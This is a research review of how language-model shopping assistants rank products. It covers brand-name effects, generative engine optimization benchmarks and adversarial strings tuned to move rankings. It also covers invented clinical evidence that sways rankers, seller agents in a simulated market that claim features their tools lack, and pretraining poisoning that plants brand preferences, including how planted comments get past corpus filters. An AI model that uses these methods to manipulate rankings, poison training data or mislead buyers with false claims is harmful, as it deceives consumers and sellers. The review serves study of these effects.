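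A buyer's profile seems to affect recommendations of mid-market brands more than those of category leaders. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) found that recommendations of category leaders were 80% consistent from one buyer to another, while up to 75% of mid-market recommendations changed. They work at a company called Unusual, and some of their samples are small, but their result fits the modest fall in Monaco and colleagues' slope, which stayed well above zero with every profile.

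### The same page under different names

For the experiment on names, Monaco and colleagues chose 24 of the questions and collected five product pages from brands' official sites for each question. They picked one page as the target, usually one that the models ranked near the middle, so that it could rise or fall. The other four pages never changed.

They replaced every brand name, product name and web address on the target page with a placeholder. They then filled the placeholders in five ways:

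- the true brand and product
- the true brand with an invented product name
- a better-known real brand with the invented product name
- a lesser-known real brand with the invented product name
- an invented brand with the invented product name

Each version came with the original text and with three rewrites that kept the facts the same. One rewrite put the decisive information first under short headings, another made the prose more fluent, and the third made it sound more authoritative. Four models, the three from the audit plus the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked the five pages with web search off. The pages were presented in ten different orders, twice each, for a total of 24 × 5 × 4 × 20 × 4 = 38,400 rankings.

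| Change to the target page | Places gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product, instead of invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand instead of an invented one, both with the invented product name | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| True product name instead of an invented one, both under the true brand | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Lesser-known real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
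| Better-known real brand instead of a lesser-known one | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Fact-preserving rewrite instead of the original text | 0.02 | −0.001 to 0.049 |

The target page's average rank was 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones, so the true names placed it 0.44 places higher. All four models favoured the true names, by between 0.24 places for DeepSeek and 0.57 for GPT. List order had a smaller effect, with the page ranking 0.27 places higher when the models saw it first than when they saw it last. Rewriting raised the page by 0.02 places.

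The models might still have recognized the brand from the text after the names were removed. When Monaco and colleagues asked them to guess whose page it was, the models were right 38% of the time. But the true name helped about as much on pages the models could not identify as on pages they could.

This is good evidence that a known name matters more than polish. It is weaker evidence that the seller's text does not matter, because the original pages were already the brands' own marketing copy. The experiment compared two professional versions of that copy, not a bad page with a good one. Monaco and colleagues also did not allow new claims of any kind, including invented clinical evidence like that in *Incumbent Advantage*, which displaced a known brand.

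Other experiments also find that the name matters when the content is the same. In an early example, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* that models such as GPT-4o were more inclined to link local brands than global ones with negative attributes. *Incumbent Advantage* reports the most extreme result, from a test in which one real skincare brand competed with nine invented ones with the same price, rating and ingredients. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. This effect is much larger than 0.44 places on a list of five full product pages, probably because the models had only the name to choose by. An invented brand needed a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars to win half the time.

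Wording can matter more when the model doesn't recognize any of the brands. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 invented brands, and pages rewritten with one method came first in 66% to 76% of rankings on three engines.

### Being known and being famous

The name experiment does not support the simple version of the memory view, which predicts that the more famous a brand is, the higher its page will rank. When Monaco and colleagues put a better-known and a lesser-known real brand on the same page, the better-known one gained only 0.05 places, which is not statistically significant, even though it had at least four times the search volume and often far more. In 15 of the questions, the researchers could also give each brand a real product of its own. Both then beat the invented brand by nearly 0.3 places and were level with each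 other.

The interval for the gain runs up to 0.22 places, so fame could still give a small advantage. But most of the measurable benefit seems to come from the model recognizing the brand at all. At least one engine had mentioned each of the lesser-known brands in the audit.

The most plausible explanation for why popular brands do so much better in the audit is that fame matters before the ranking, when the model comes up with names and writes its searches. A moderately known moisturizer may do well when the model compares its page with a famous brand's, but still lose most of the time because the model's searches usually don't find its page. Monaco and colleagues did not test this directly, since the ranking experiment had no search step.

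A familiar name can also make a model less likely to recommend a product. Chen and Koudas gave models short profiles of five competing products, with the brand names either visible or hidden. When the names were visible, Spectrum, a cable company, appeared among ChatGPT's top three picks 33 percentage points less often. Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. In another test, they told the model that the names were assigned at random and carried no information. The same profile still made the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. So recommendations depend on what the model has learned about a brand as well as on whether it knows the name. Neither experiment shows where in training the model learned this.

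An invented name is also an imperfect stand-in for a new company, which would usually have a website, some reviews and perhaps some press coverage that a search could find. Monaco and colleagues suggest switching search on and testing brands founded after a model's training ended.

### Rewriting tested on six kinds of content

Rewriting also has a small effect outside Italian product pages. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested GEO methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. It covers product recommendation (retail goods, video games and books) and question answering (general web questions, news and debates). In the retail task, for example, the model received ten product descriptions and recommended the best five. The researchers rewrote one description and measured how many places earlier the model cited it.

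They took most of their methods from the original GEO paper, including adding statistics, quotations or citations and adopting an authoritative tone. They added one method that combines several of these and another that puts a short summary for language models at the top of the page. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain. The summary helped for retail goods and video games, and the combined method helped for retail goods. (They count nine methods, but their results list a tenth, adding technical terms, which also had no significant effect.) With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and all of them lowered the average rank of retail products.

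Even the summary, which had the best result, raised retail products by only 0.36 places on average. It raised 26.2% of them, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were. Moving a product's unchanged description to the top of the model's input raised the product by 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of sellers using the same method from one of ten to all ten, and the average gain per seller fell steadily towards zero. A GEO agency's method can therefore help its first client in a category much more than its fifth.

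These results weaken the case that sellers' text decides the recommendation, but they do not show that the model's memory does. Puerto and colleagues did not vary brand names, and the strongest influence they found was the order of the documents. In a deployed engine, retrieval sets that order. The model's memory can affect it through the queries the model writes, but links, relevance and ordinary search optimization can also affect it.

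### Where the "up to 40%" claim comes from

The GEO trade has a much more optimistic figure. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, reported that optimization could raise a source's visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. They took the top five Google results for each question, gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rewrote one of them in nine different ways. Their main measure of visibility is the share of the answer that cites the source, with earlier sentences counting for more:

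visibility = Σ (words in sentence s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the source, and the researchers then scaled the scores so that the five sources add up to 100. Adding quotations raised the average score from 19.3 to 27.2, a relative increase of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. A more authoritative tone made no significant difference, and stuffing the page with keywords lowered the score.

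The 40% figure is real, but as Martinez points out, it applies to a source the model has already been given. It does not mean that a search is 40% more likely to find the page or that 40% more people will visit it. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested 200 examples on Perplexity, where the best methods improved their two visibility measures by 22% and 37%. According to Martinez, they uploaded the texts as files, so this test did not measure retrieval either.

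The gains also took visibility away from other sources. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five sources, the one Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the one it ranked first lost 30.3%.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their different results mainly to the choice of measure, since an answer can devote more words to a product without recommending it earlier. They also argue that the original position-adjusted scores support their findings because they are slightly lower than the plain word counts. That argument is weak, since adding quotations still raised the position-adjusted score by 41%. The simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things with different models. In the original benchmark, 80% of the queries are requests for information and only 10% concern a purchase or similar transaction, so the 40% figure is poor evidence about which moisturizer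 a chatbot would recommend first.

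## How far text moves a ranking, and when it beats a known brand

CORE moved the last of ten products to first place in about four cases out of five, but Monaco and colleagues found that a fact-preserving rewrite raised a page by only 0.02 places. The two experiments differ in many ways. CORE always promoted the bottom product, allowed any argument and revised it after each new ranking, whereas Monaco and colleagues usually promoted a page from the middle of the list and allowed no new claims. Finding out which differences matter requires studies that test many kinds of text in the same way, or that compare the effect of a brand name directly with that of a claim.

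### Fifteen methods on the same targets

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of promoting an item, with the same ranking prompt and scoring script for each. It took 83 lists of seven to ten items from five existing datasets and made every item the target once, for 729 targets. Most targets are products, and a few are news articles or web pages. The ranker processed each list in ten random orders, both before and after the promotional edit. The study used the target's median rank across those orders, which removes most of the effect of list position.

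Three of the methods append a string optimized on the ranker's weights, much like the text in the coffee-machine experiment. Two append fluent text that a language model writes. One of these writes its text only once, while the other, TAP, uses the resulting rankings to revise its text, as Pfrommer and colleagues did, for up to five rounds. The remaining ten rewrite the whole description in a fixed style without using the ranker.

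The measure is normalized rank gain:

normalized rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A product that rises from seventh to third in a list of ten gains four of a possible nine places and scores 4/9, or 0.44. A product that rises from last to first scores 1. The table shows results with the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Method | Normalized rank gain | Places in a list of ten | Targets moved to first place |
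|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text revised with feedback (TAP) | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Rewrite combining all the styles | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Rewrite adding citations | 0.098 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Rewrite adding statistics | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Summary for language models at the top | 0.079 | 0.7 | 15% |
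| Fluent text, single attempt | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Best of the strings optimized on weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |

TAP's gain of 1.6 places is much smaller than CORE's results, partly because the two tests chose their targets differently. TAP used every item as a target, including items that already ranked first and could not rise. In a list of ten, the average item starts at 5.5 and can rise 4.5 places, so even a method that put every target first would score only about 0.5. TAP achieved a little over a third of that. CORE promoted only products in last place, where a perfect method would score 1.

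Feedback from the ranker clearly helps, since the same small model wrote the text for TAP and for the single attempt. TAP's lead over the combined rewrite is less certain. It was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and the two methods tied when GPT-4o-mini was the ranker.

The order of the methods was much the same with all four language models used as rankers, but the size of the gains varied. The combined rewrite gained 0.279 with Mistral-7B and 0.082 with GPT-4o-mini, and no method gained more than 0.099 with GPT-4o-mini. Gains also varied with the products. TAP gained 0.32 on products from Pfrommer and colleagues' dataset and 0.05 on three catalogues that Kumar and Lakkaraju released.

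Puerto and colleagues had tested the same ten styles and found almost no significant gains, but the two studies agree more than this suggests. On the 60 items from Puerto and colleagues' collection, the combined rewrite gained 0.18 and the summary 0.17, and these were also the two methods that had helped in the earlier study. Adding quotations, citations or statistics gained only 0.03 to 0.05 on those items. Quotations gained about 0.2 on the two largest datasets, possibly because these consist of shortened product descriptions, where an added quotation makes up more of the text.

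### Why strings tuned on the weights gained least

All three strings did worse on average than fluent text from a single attempt, even though their makers could use the ranker's weights to calculate which change would help most.

The strings probably failed because the optimization partly fits them to one prompt, which also weakened the coffee-machine text when the products changed places. Nimase and colleagues optimized the strings using each of the three methods' own instructions and wording of the request, then ranked the products under a different prompt. A seller who had a copy of the model but didn't know the shop's instructions would face the same problem. Unlike praise from a buyer, a garbled string has no meaning that carries over to a new prompt. The order of the products cannot explain the failure, because all three methods shuffled the list during optimization.

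Access to the weights may still help. TAP was the only method that could test its text under the final prompt, and nobody optimized a string on that prompt for comparison. The averages also hide some success. One of the methods gained 0.18 on Pfrommer and colleagues' products but lowered the target's rank on two other datasets.

The measured gain from a text can depend more on how researchers score it than on the text itself. Nimase and colleagues generated strings with StealthRank's published code and found a mean gain of 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script, but 0.05 for the same strings under the shared protocol. On one dataset, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. StealthRank's script used an older Llama model's conversation format and a different product layout and request wording, while the shared protocol also took the median over ten orders. The researchers did not test these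 differences separately, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Still, the fivefold difference is a good reason to treat any gain that a method's inventors measured with their own script, including CORE's, as a high estimate.

### Newer models and hand-written advice

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini are far weaker than the models that shoppers now use. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested newer rankers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Its 13,746 requests come from a Reddit forum about durable products and average 59 words. One asks for a solid toaster that won't throw the toast onto the floor. Each request is paired with ten Amazon listings. A model that hasn't seen the request rewrites one listing, chosen at random, and the test measures how many places that listing moves. The main results cover 2,000 requests.

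Most hand-written advice was neutral or harmful. The researchers wrote 15 sets of instructions based on common GEO tips and gave them to GPT-4.1. Only four did at least as well as a one-sentence request to make the listing rank higher, and the best of the four gained 0.14 places on average across the five rankers. Turning the listing into an advertisement lowered it by 1.8 places.

An authoritative tone lowered products by 0.6 places in *E-GEO*, although it had raised them by 0.7 in the tests by Nimase and colleagues. Two differences probably explain most of this. The instructions in *E-GEO* asked for guarantees and claims to be the best product, which the other study deliberately left out. *E-GEO* also told its rankers to put products with misleading or exaggerated claims near the bottom.

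The choice of rewriting model mattered more than most of the tips. With the same one-sentence request, rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude each raised products by nearly 0.6 places on average, while GPT-4o-mini's lowered them by about 0.4. Nimase and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their rewrites, as Puerto and colleagues had, so both studies may understate how much rewriting with a better model can help. Length does not explain the difference, since GPT-5's versions were about 14 words shorter than the originals, while GPT-4.1's were about 170 words longer and did poorly.

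Bagga and colleagues then used a program to improve the 15 sets of instructions. At each step, the program tested the current version on 100 listings with four rankers, and a language model proposed a revision based on the scores of all versions so far. GPT-5 and Claude were not among the four, so their results show whether the improvements carry over to other rankers. Of the 75 combinations of instructions and ranker, 63 improved. The instructions also became more alike as they were revised. Most eventually called for text that matches how buyers phrase their requests, includes headings, bullet points and typical uses, and leaves the facts unchanged.

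Systematic optimization therefore worked, but much of the improvement only undid damage. The best revised instructions raised products by 0.29 places on average, about half of what GPT-5 achieved with a single plain sentence of instruction. GPT-4.1 wrote the text for the revised instructions, and nobody optimized instructions for GPT-5. For one revised set, three volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and scored their faithfulness at 91 out of 100. That set raised products by 0.12 places, which is more than Monaco and colleagues measured for rewrites that add almost no new claims, but still a small fraction of one place.

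### A known name against a better rating

Unlike these studies, *Incumbent Advantage*, by Xi Chu and YuPeng Hou, varies the brand name as well as the text. Each product is a short entry with a name, price, rating, review count and brief description. One brand is real, such as CeraVe for moisturizer, and the others are invented. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose among the products for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

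The known brand won all 670 skincare trials in which the products had identical specifications. Chu and Hou repeated the test with charging cables and batteries, whose quality is easier to judge from a specification, and the known brands, Anker and Duracell, again won every valid trial.

The advantage was easy to overcome. In comparisons of two products, the unknown brand won 6.0% of the time with an equal rating and 64.3% with a rating 0.1 stars higher. A straight line between these two points gives the advantage it needs to win half the time:

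0.1 × (50 − 6.0) ÷ (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

A price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect. When the unknown brand had clearly better specifications overall, the known brand won only 3% of the time.

The threshold of 0.075 stars is an average over three models with very different results. With an advantage of 0.1 stars, the unknown brand won 92% of trials on GPT-4o-mini, 83% on Gemini and 22% on Claude. On Claude, its win rate levelled off at 42.5%, so it did not win half the time at any rating advantage tested.

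Another test varied the brand, specifications and order of products in lists of ten. Known and unknown brands both had an average rank of 1.00 with excellent specifications, and both came close to last with poor ones. With middling specifications, known brands averaged 1.50 and unknown ones 5.62. A familiar name seems to act as a tiebreaker when the specifications don't settle the ranking.

Chu and Hou calculate that the specifications explain 82.4% of the variation in rank and the brand only 1.2%. These shares depend on how much better the researchers made the good products than the bad ones. In a test of ten similar creams, the brand's share would be much larger.

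### Invented evidence against a known name

A small difference in rating can beat a known brand, so a sentence that resembles evidence of quality might too. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical and added a persuasive passage to the unknown brand's description. The appeal to authority claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that it had worked in a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, which never took place. The table shows how often the unknown brand beat the known one with added text, compared with about 4% without it.

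| Added text | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, with an invented trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Popularity with other buyers | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with pricier products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning of harm without the product | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Ordinary sales pressure had little effect on the models, but a made-up trial often worked. Stronger claims were not always more effective. When the authority text mentioned a famous university and an award, the unknown brand's share of wins rose to 92.5% on GPT-4o-mini but fell to 8.8% on Claude. Combining claims of authority and popularity also made them less effective on Claude.

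Chu and Hou convert these results into stars by finding the rating advantage that produced the same share of wins in the first experiment. The 73.3% for invented evidence corresponds to about 0.17 stars. This estimate is very uncertain because the unknown brand's share changes little with rating near that point, and higher ratings never raised it above 76.7%. The 95% interval for invented evidence runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end corresponds to about 0.09 stars, and no rating advantage in the experiment produced a share as high as the upper end.

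Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a claim more directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same specifications and price, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They took the price increase as the value of the sentence. Buecheler and colleagues point out that Chu and Hou tested claims and prices in separate experiments, whereas their own experiment sets a claim against a higher price in the same choice.

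With GPT-4o, a sentence saying that audio experts recommend a pair of headphones offset a price about 20% higher. A claim to be the best-selling model, with over 100,000 customers, offset a 21% higher price, but calling the product a popular choice offset less than 1%. A claim of limited stock offset 1.6%, close to the 1.3% discount that Chu and Hou calculated for a scarcity claim using a very different method.

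On Claude Sonnet, the experts' recommendation offset a price increase of only 1.6%. Every model in the comparison, including Claude, preferred the recommended product at equal prices, but Claude is so sensitive to price that a small increase outweighed the recommendation. For GPT-4o, the effect also depended on whether the recommendation was relevant. A coffee machine recommended by audio experts could cost only 1.9% more, compared with about 22% when the experts' field matched the product.

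### Does the explanation hold?

These results suggest that the two bodies of evidence can be reconciled if style alone has little effect on a ranking, a claim that looks like evidence has a large effect, and a known name decides between products that are otherwise close. Monaco and colleagues found a large effect from names and almost none from rewriting because they ruled out new claims. On the scale used by Nimase and colleagues, the true names in Monaco and colleagues' study gained 0.11 (0.44 of four possible places), and the rewrites gained 0.005. Adding quotations gained 0.105 in *GEO-BENCH*, about as much as a known name, although the lists and the rankers were different.

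The 15 methods offer one test of this account. Four of the rewriting styles mainly make the wording more fluent, simpler, more technical or more unusual, and none of them gained more than 0.03 with any of the language models. The three that add quotations, citations or statistics gained 0.09 to 0.105 with the main ranker. Since these methods are instructions for rewriting a description, the rewriting model presumably invented much of what it added. Nimase and colleagues also ranked the products with a cross-encoder, a smaller kind of model that scores how well each text matches the request. With the cross-encoder, adding statistics or quotations lowered the target's rank, and adding citations left it unchanged. So these additions do not seem to work by making the text more relevant to the request.

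An authoritative tone is a partial exception, with a gain of 0.083. But those rewrites included claims that the product was the ultimate choice, so they changed more than the style.

Buecheler and colleagues described one product as a purchase that nine out of ten buyers keep and the other as one that one in ten returns. The two statements give the same information, yet with GPT-4o the first offset a 22% higher price. The difference in wording had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Restating a rating on a different scale, or a percentage as a fraction, had no effect on GPT-4o. In another test, twelve truthful versions of a single description offset prices between 2.3% and 8.0% higher. Wording can therefore matter without any new facts, at least when it changes whether a fact sounds good or bad.

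The account also requires the ranker to give weight to the evidence, and newer models do not always do so. Bagga and colleagues tested invented claims on 200 of their requests. Listings with made-up statistics fell by 3.3 places on GPT-5, 2.2 on Gemini and 1.6 on Claude, but rose by about 1.7 on both DeepSeek and Llama 4. Listings with fake awards or made-up reviews also fell on the first three models and rose on the other two. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with their simple defence, gains come from better content rather than manipulation, but their figures support this for only three of the five rankers.

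Gemini 3 Flash chose the product with the invented trial 99% of the time in *Incumbent Advantage*, but it penalized invented statistics in *E-GEO*. The most likely reason is that only the rankers in *E-GEO* were told to penalize misleading claims, though the invented claims there may also have been cruder. *E-GEO* did not test the rankers without that instruction, so it cannot show how much of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

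The main confounding factor is how much other information the ranker has. The entries in *Incumbent Advantage* were short and nearly identical, so any difference could settle the choice. A known name counted for much less on the full product pages that Monaco and colleagues used. Invented evidence would probably be somewhat less effective on full pages too, but nobody has tested it alongside known names on such pages with current models. The age and size of the models also matter. The main ranker in *GEO-BENCH* has only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, the model most susceptible to sales pressure in Chu and Hou's second experiment, is old and small.

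Retrieval can remove the known brand before the ranking step. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that compared each product's description with the shopper's request. The known brand's average position was 8.5 out of ten, and when only the top five products went on to the ranker, it was never among them unless a rival had added a claim of authority. Real engines may behave differently, since their queries can contain brand names. Heavy advertising does not ensure that a model will recommend a large brand either. Malthouse and colleagues found that advertising spending did little to predict a brand's recommendations once they had accounted for search interest and online conversation.

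### When every seller optimizes

In most of these experiments, only one seller changes its text. In their third experiment, Chu and Hou gradually increased the number of unknown brands that claimed clinical evidence, while the known brand kept its neutral description.

| Unknown brands with invented evidence | Trials won by the known brand |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
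| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

When only one brand had invented evidence, that brand got about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine brands had it, the evidence no longer set any of them apart, and the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. Claude did so in 99.4% of trials and Gemini in 84.9%.

Chu and Hou's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found among sellers who inject text doesn't quite fit, because those sellers lost recommendations as a group, whereas the nine unknown brands here started with none and ended with 6.2% between them. Chu and Hou also warn that a brand becomes invisible if it doesn't optimize, because the models never chose an unknown brand without added evidence in 1,414 trials where some rival had it. But the models never chose an unknown brand before anybody optimized either, so these brands were already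 invisible. In practice, a known brand would probably respond with evidence of its own, which this experiment did not allow.

Citations show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the visibility measure from the original GEO study, which divides 100 points among five sources, so the average source gets 20. It varied how many of a page's four rivals used GEO, from none to all. Averaged over these conditions, an unedited page got 18.0 points with one model and 19.2 with another. When all four rivals used GEO, pages rewritten in a single style got fewer points than an unedited page got when no one used it.

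Sourirajan and colleagues at Capital One also trained a model to read the rival pages and choose a combination of styles. It averaged 29.9 points and lost the least as competition grew. But in a separate test, its rewrites scored 4.9 for faithfulness, compared with 8.3 for unedited pages. That score does not distinguish an invented fact from a true one that the original page left out, but it suggests that much of the gain came from adding material rather than presenting the same material better.

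Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, studied a market in which AI agents write the sellers' text. The products were real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. In every round, a seller agent could rewrite its tool's description, and its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each question based only on the descriptions, since the tools had random code names and equal prices. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer.

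All five models that acted as sellers claimed more and more features, including some that their tools seldom delivered. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and website, the most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points. With four of the models, buyers moved mainly to other capable tools and got about as many answers as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and buyers started to choose by position in the list. The share of questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30% for Amazon, where random choice would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% for Instagram.

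In *Incumbent Advantage*, the models returned to favoring the familiar brand when products made the same claim. The buyers here saw no brand names, so they relied on list order instead. Every seller had the same one-sentence instruction, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's final descriptions on Amazon contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own sample of the tool's output contradicted. No other model averaged more than 0.8.

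## Whether promotional text in training corpora leaves a lasting preference

Text in a training corpus could influence every answer a chatbot gives on the subject, including those it gives without searching, whereas text on a web page can influence an answer only when a search returns that page. If a chatbot favours a famous moisturizer, the cause may be years of that brand's marketing in the corpus.

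Promotional text can leave a lasting preference only if it gets through developers' data cleaning, changes the model during pretraining, and has an effect that survives fine-tuning and preference training. Different experiments test different steps. Most use pretraining poisoning, which means planting text in a training corpus to change what the finished model says. This lets researchers control how much of the text the model sees, but the planted text is quite unlike ordinary marketing copy.

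### What gets through the cleaning

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web, especially the Common Crawl Foundation's archive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes some typical cleaning steps. Its developers dropped pages whose addresses contained blacklisted words, which removed about 1% of the data, and deleted shop boilerplate such as "items in cart". These steps are not designed to remove promotional text such as a paragraph praising a moisturizer.

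Cleaned corpora still contain promotional text. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a corpus already put through standard filters. They classed 2.23% of the lines as promotional or spam. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned corpus into 24 page formats, including one for product pages and one for spam and ads.

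So some marketing text does reach the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a particular kind of text is to get there. They studied public comments, which let people put text on sites they do not own. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

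They found comments on 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages they sampled. To estimate the other two probabilities, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live sites. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters used for Olmo 3's corpus then kept 5.5% of those pages. General rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a language filter let through 40.4% of the rest, and a quality filter 47.1% of what remained. The result is

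0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

A planted comment could therefore enter the corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus, which is smaller. Measured against the finished corpus, the figure for comments would be higher. But the estimate also assumes strangers can post on every page with comments. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found forms that required no account on only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and spam protection that is invisible in a saved page would lower it further.

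The filters remove planted comments mostly because of the pages they are on. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, and revising the planted text over several rounds with GPT-4.1 did not significantly improve its survival rate. The filters score each page as a whole, so a promotional comment below a good travel article usually stays in if the article does. Graf and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that developers process comments separately from the main text.

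### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Programmatic advertisements, which networks sell through automated auctions, did not get into the corpus. A page normally contains only an empty slot for such an advertisement. A script fills the slot when a browser loads the page, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 ad units in its archive and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none was a text advertisement.

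They also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that runs scripts. About three-quarters of the ad units then held an advertisement in a frame from another site, and browsers keep such a frame's contents separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's topic suggestions and stray code, not text written by advertisers.

This test left out sponsored articles, advertisements styled as editorial content, and affiliate links because the site's owner controls them. They are usually part of the page's text, so a crawler can save them like any other paragraph. Along with sellers' product pages, they are probably much more important sources of marketing text in a corpus than banner advertisements or planted comments.

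Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on 300 documents with planted claims that one company or product was better than another. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each document in the style of Wikipedia, the claim survived in 65.3% of them. Random characters planted in the same way survived in only 1.2%. A good paraphrase keeps a document's meaning, which includes a claim that Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault but not a string of random characters. Rewriting can therefore remove garbled text from a corpus while leaving most promotional claims in place.

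### The first direct test

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether planted product preferences survive all of training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Planted text made up 0.1% of those tokens.

The planted text covered 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons with false answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. The researchers planted 40 of them as short dialogues between a user and an assistant and kept the other 10 for testing. In the product dialogues, the assistant always preferred the same brand in each pair. The researchers had picked that brand at random so that the products' real merits could not explain the results.

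To test a model, they gave it one of the unused questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers, one favouring each brand. For instance, one answer might be that HP's printers use ink more efficiently, and the other that Epson's do. If they had planted a preference for HP, they counted the planting as successful when the model gave the HP answer the higher probability.

After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models still preferred the planted brands more often than models trained on clean text did. The bias could affect anyone who asked for that comparison, because it did not depend on a special phrase in the question. It also had no clear relationship to model size.

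However, Zhang and colleagues used a very large dose. They planted 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the 100 billion used in training, but had only 4,000 dialogues to plant. That is 25,000 tokens per dialogue, so the model must have seen each short exchange hundreds of times. They also found an effect with only 0.001% of tokens, but those tests used a planted command that made the model produce gibberish. They did not show that so little text can change a product preference.

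### Planted comparisons in models of five sizes

Graf and colleagues tested lower doses of planted preferences. The preferences were for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, and each pair had its own set of models. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions and answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

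Each model's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the planted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score. The planted text labelled the user's and assistant's turns, except in the last column.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% of tokens | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% | After, 0.1%, no dialogue labels |
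|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text at the highest dose shifted models of every size by about 19 to 21 points, and removing the dialogue labels made little difference. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. With unlabeled text, the effect nearly vanished in the two largest models. Unlabeled text is the closest format to ordinary prose, so its results are the most relevant to marketing copy.

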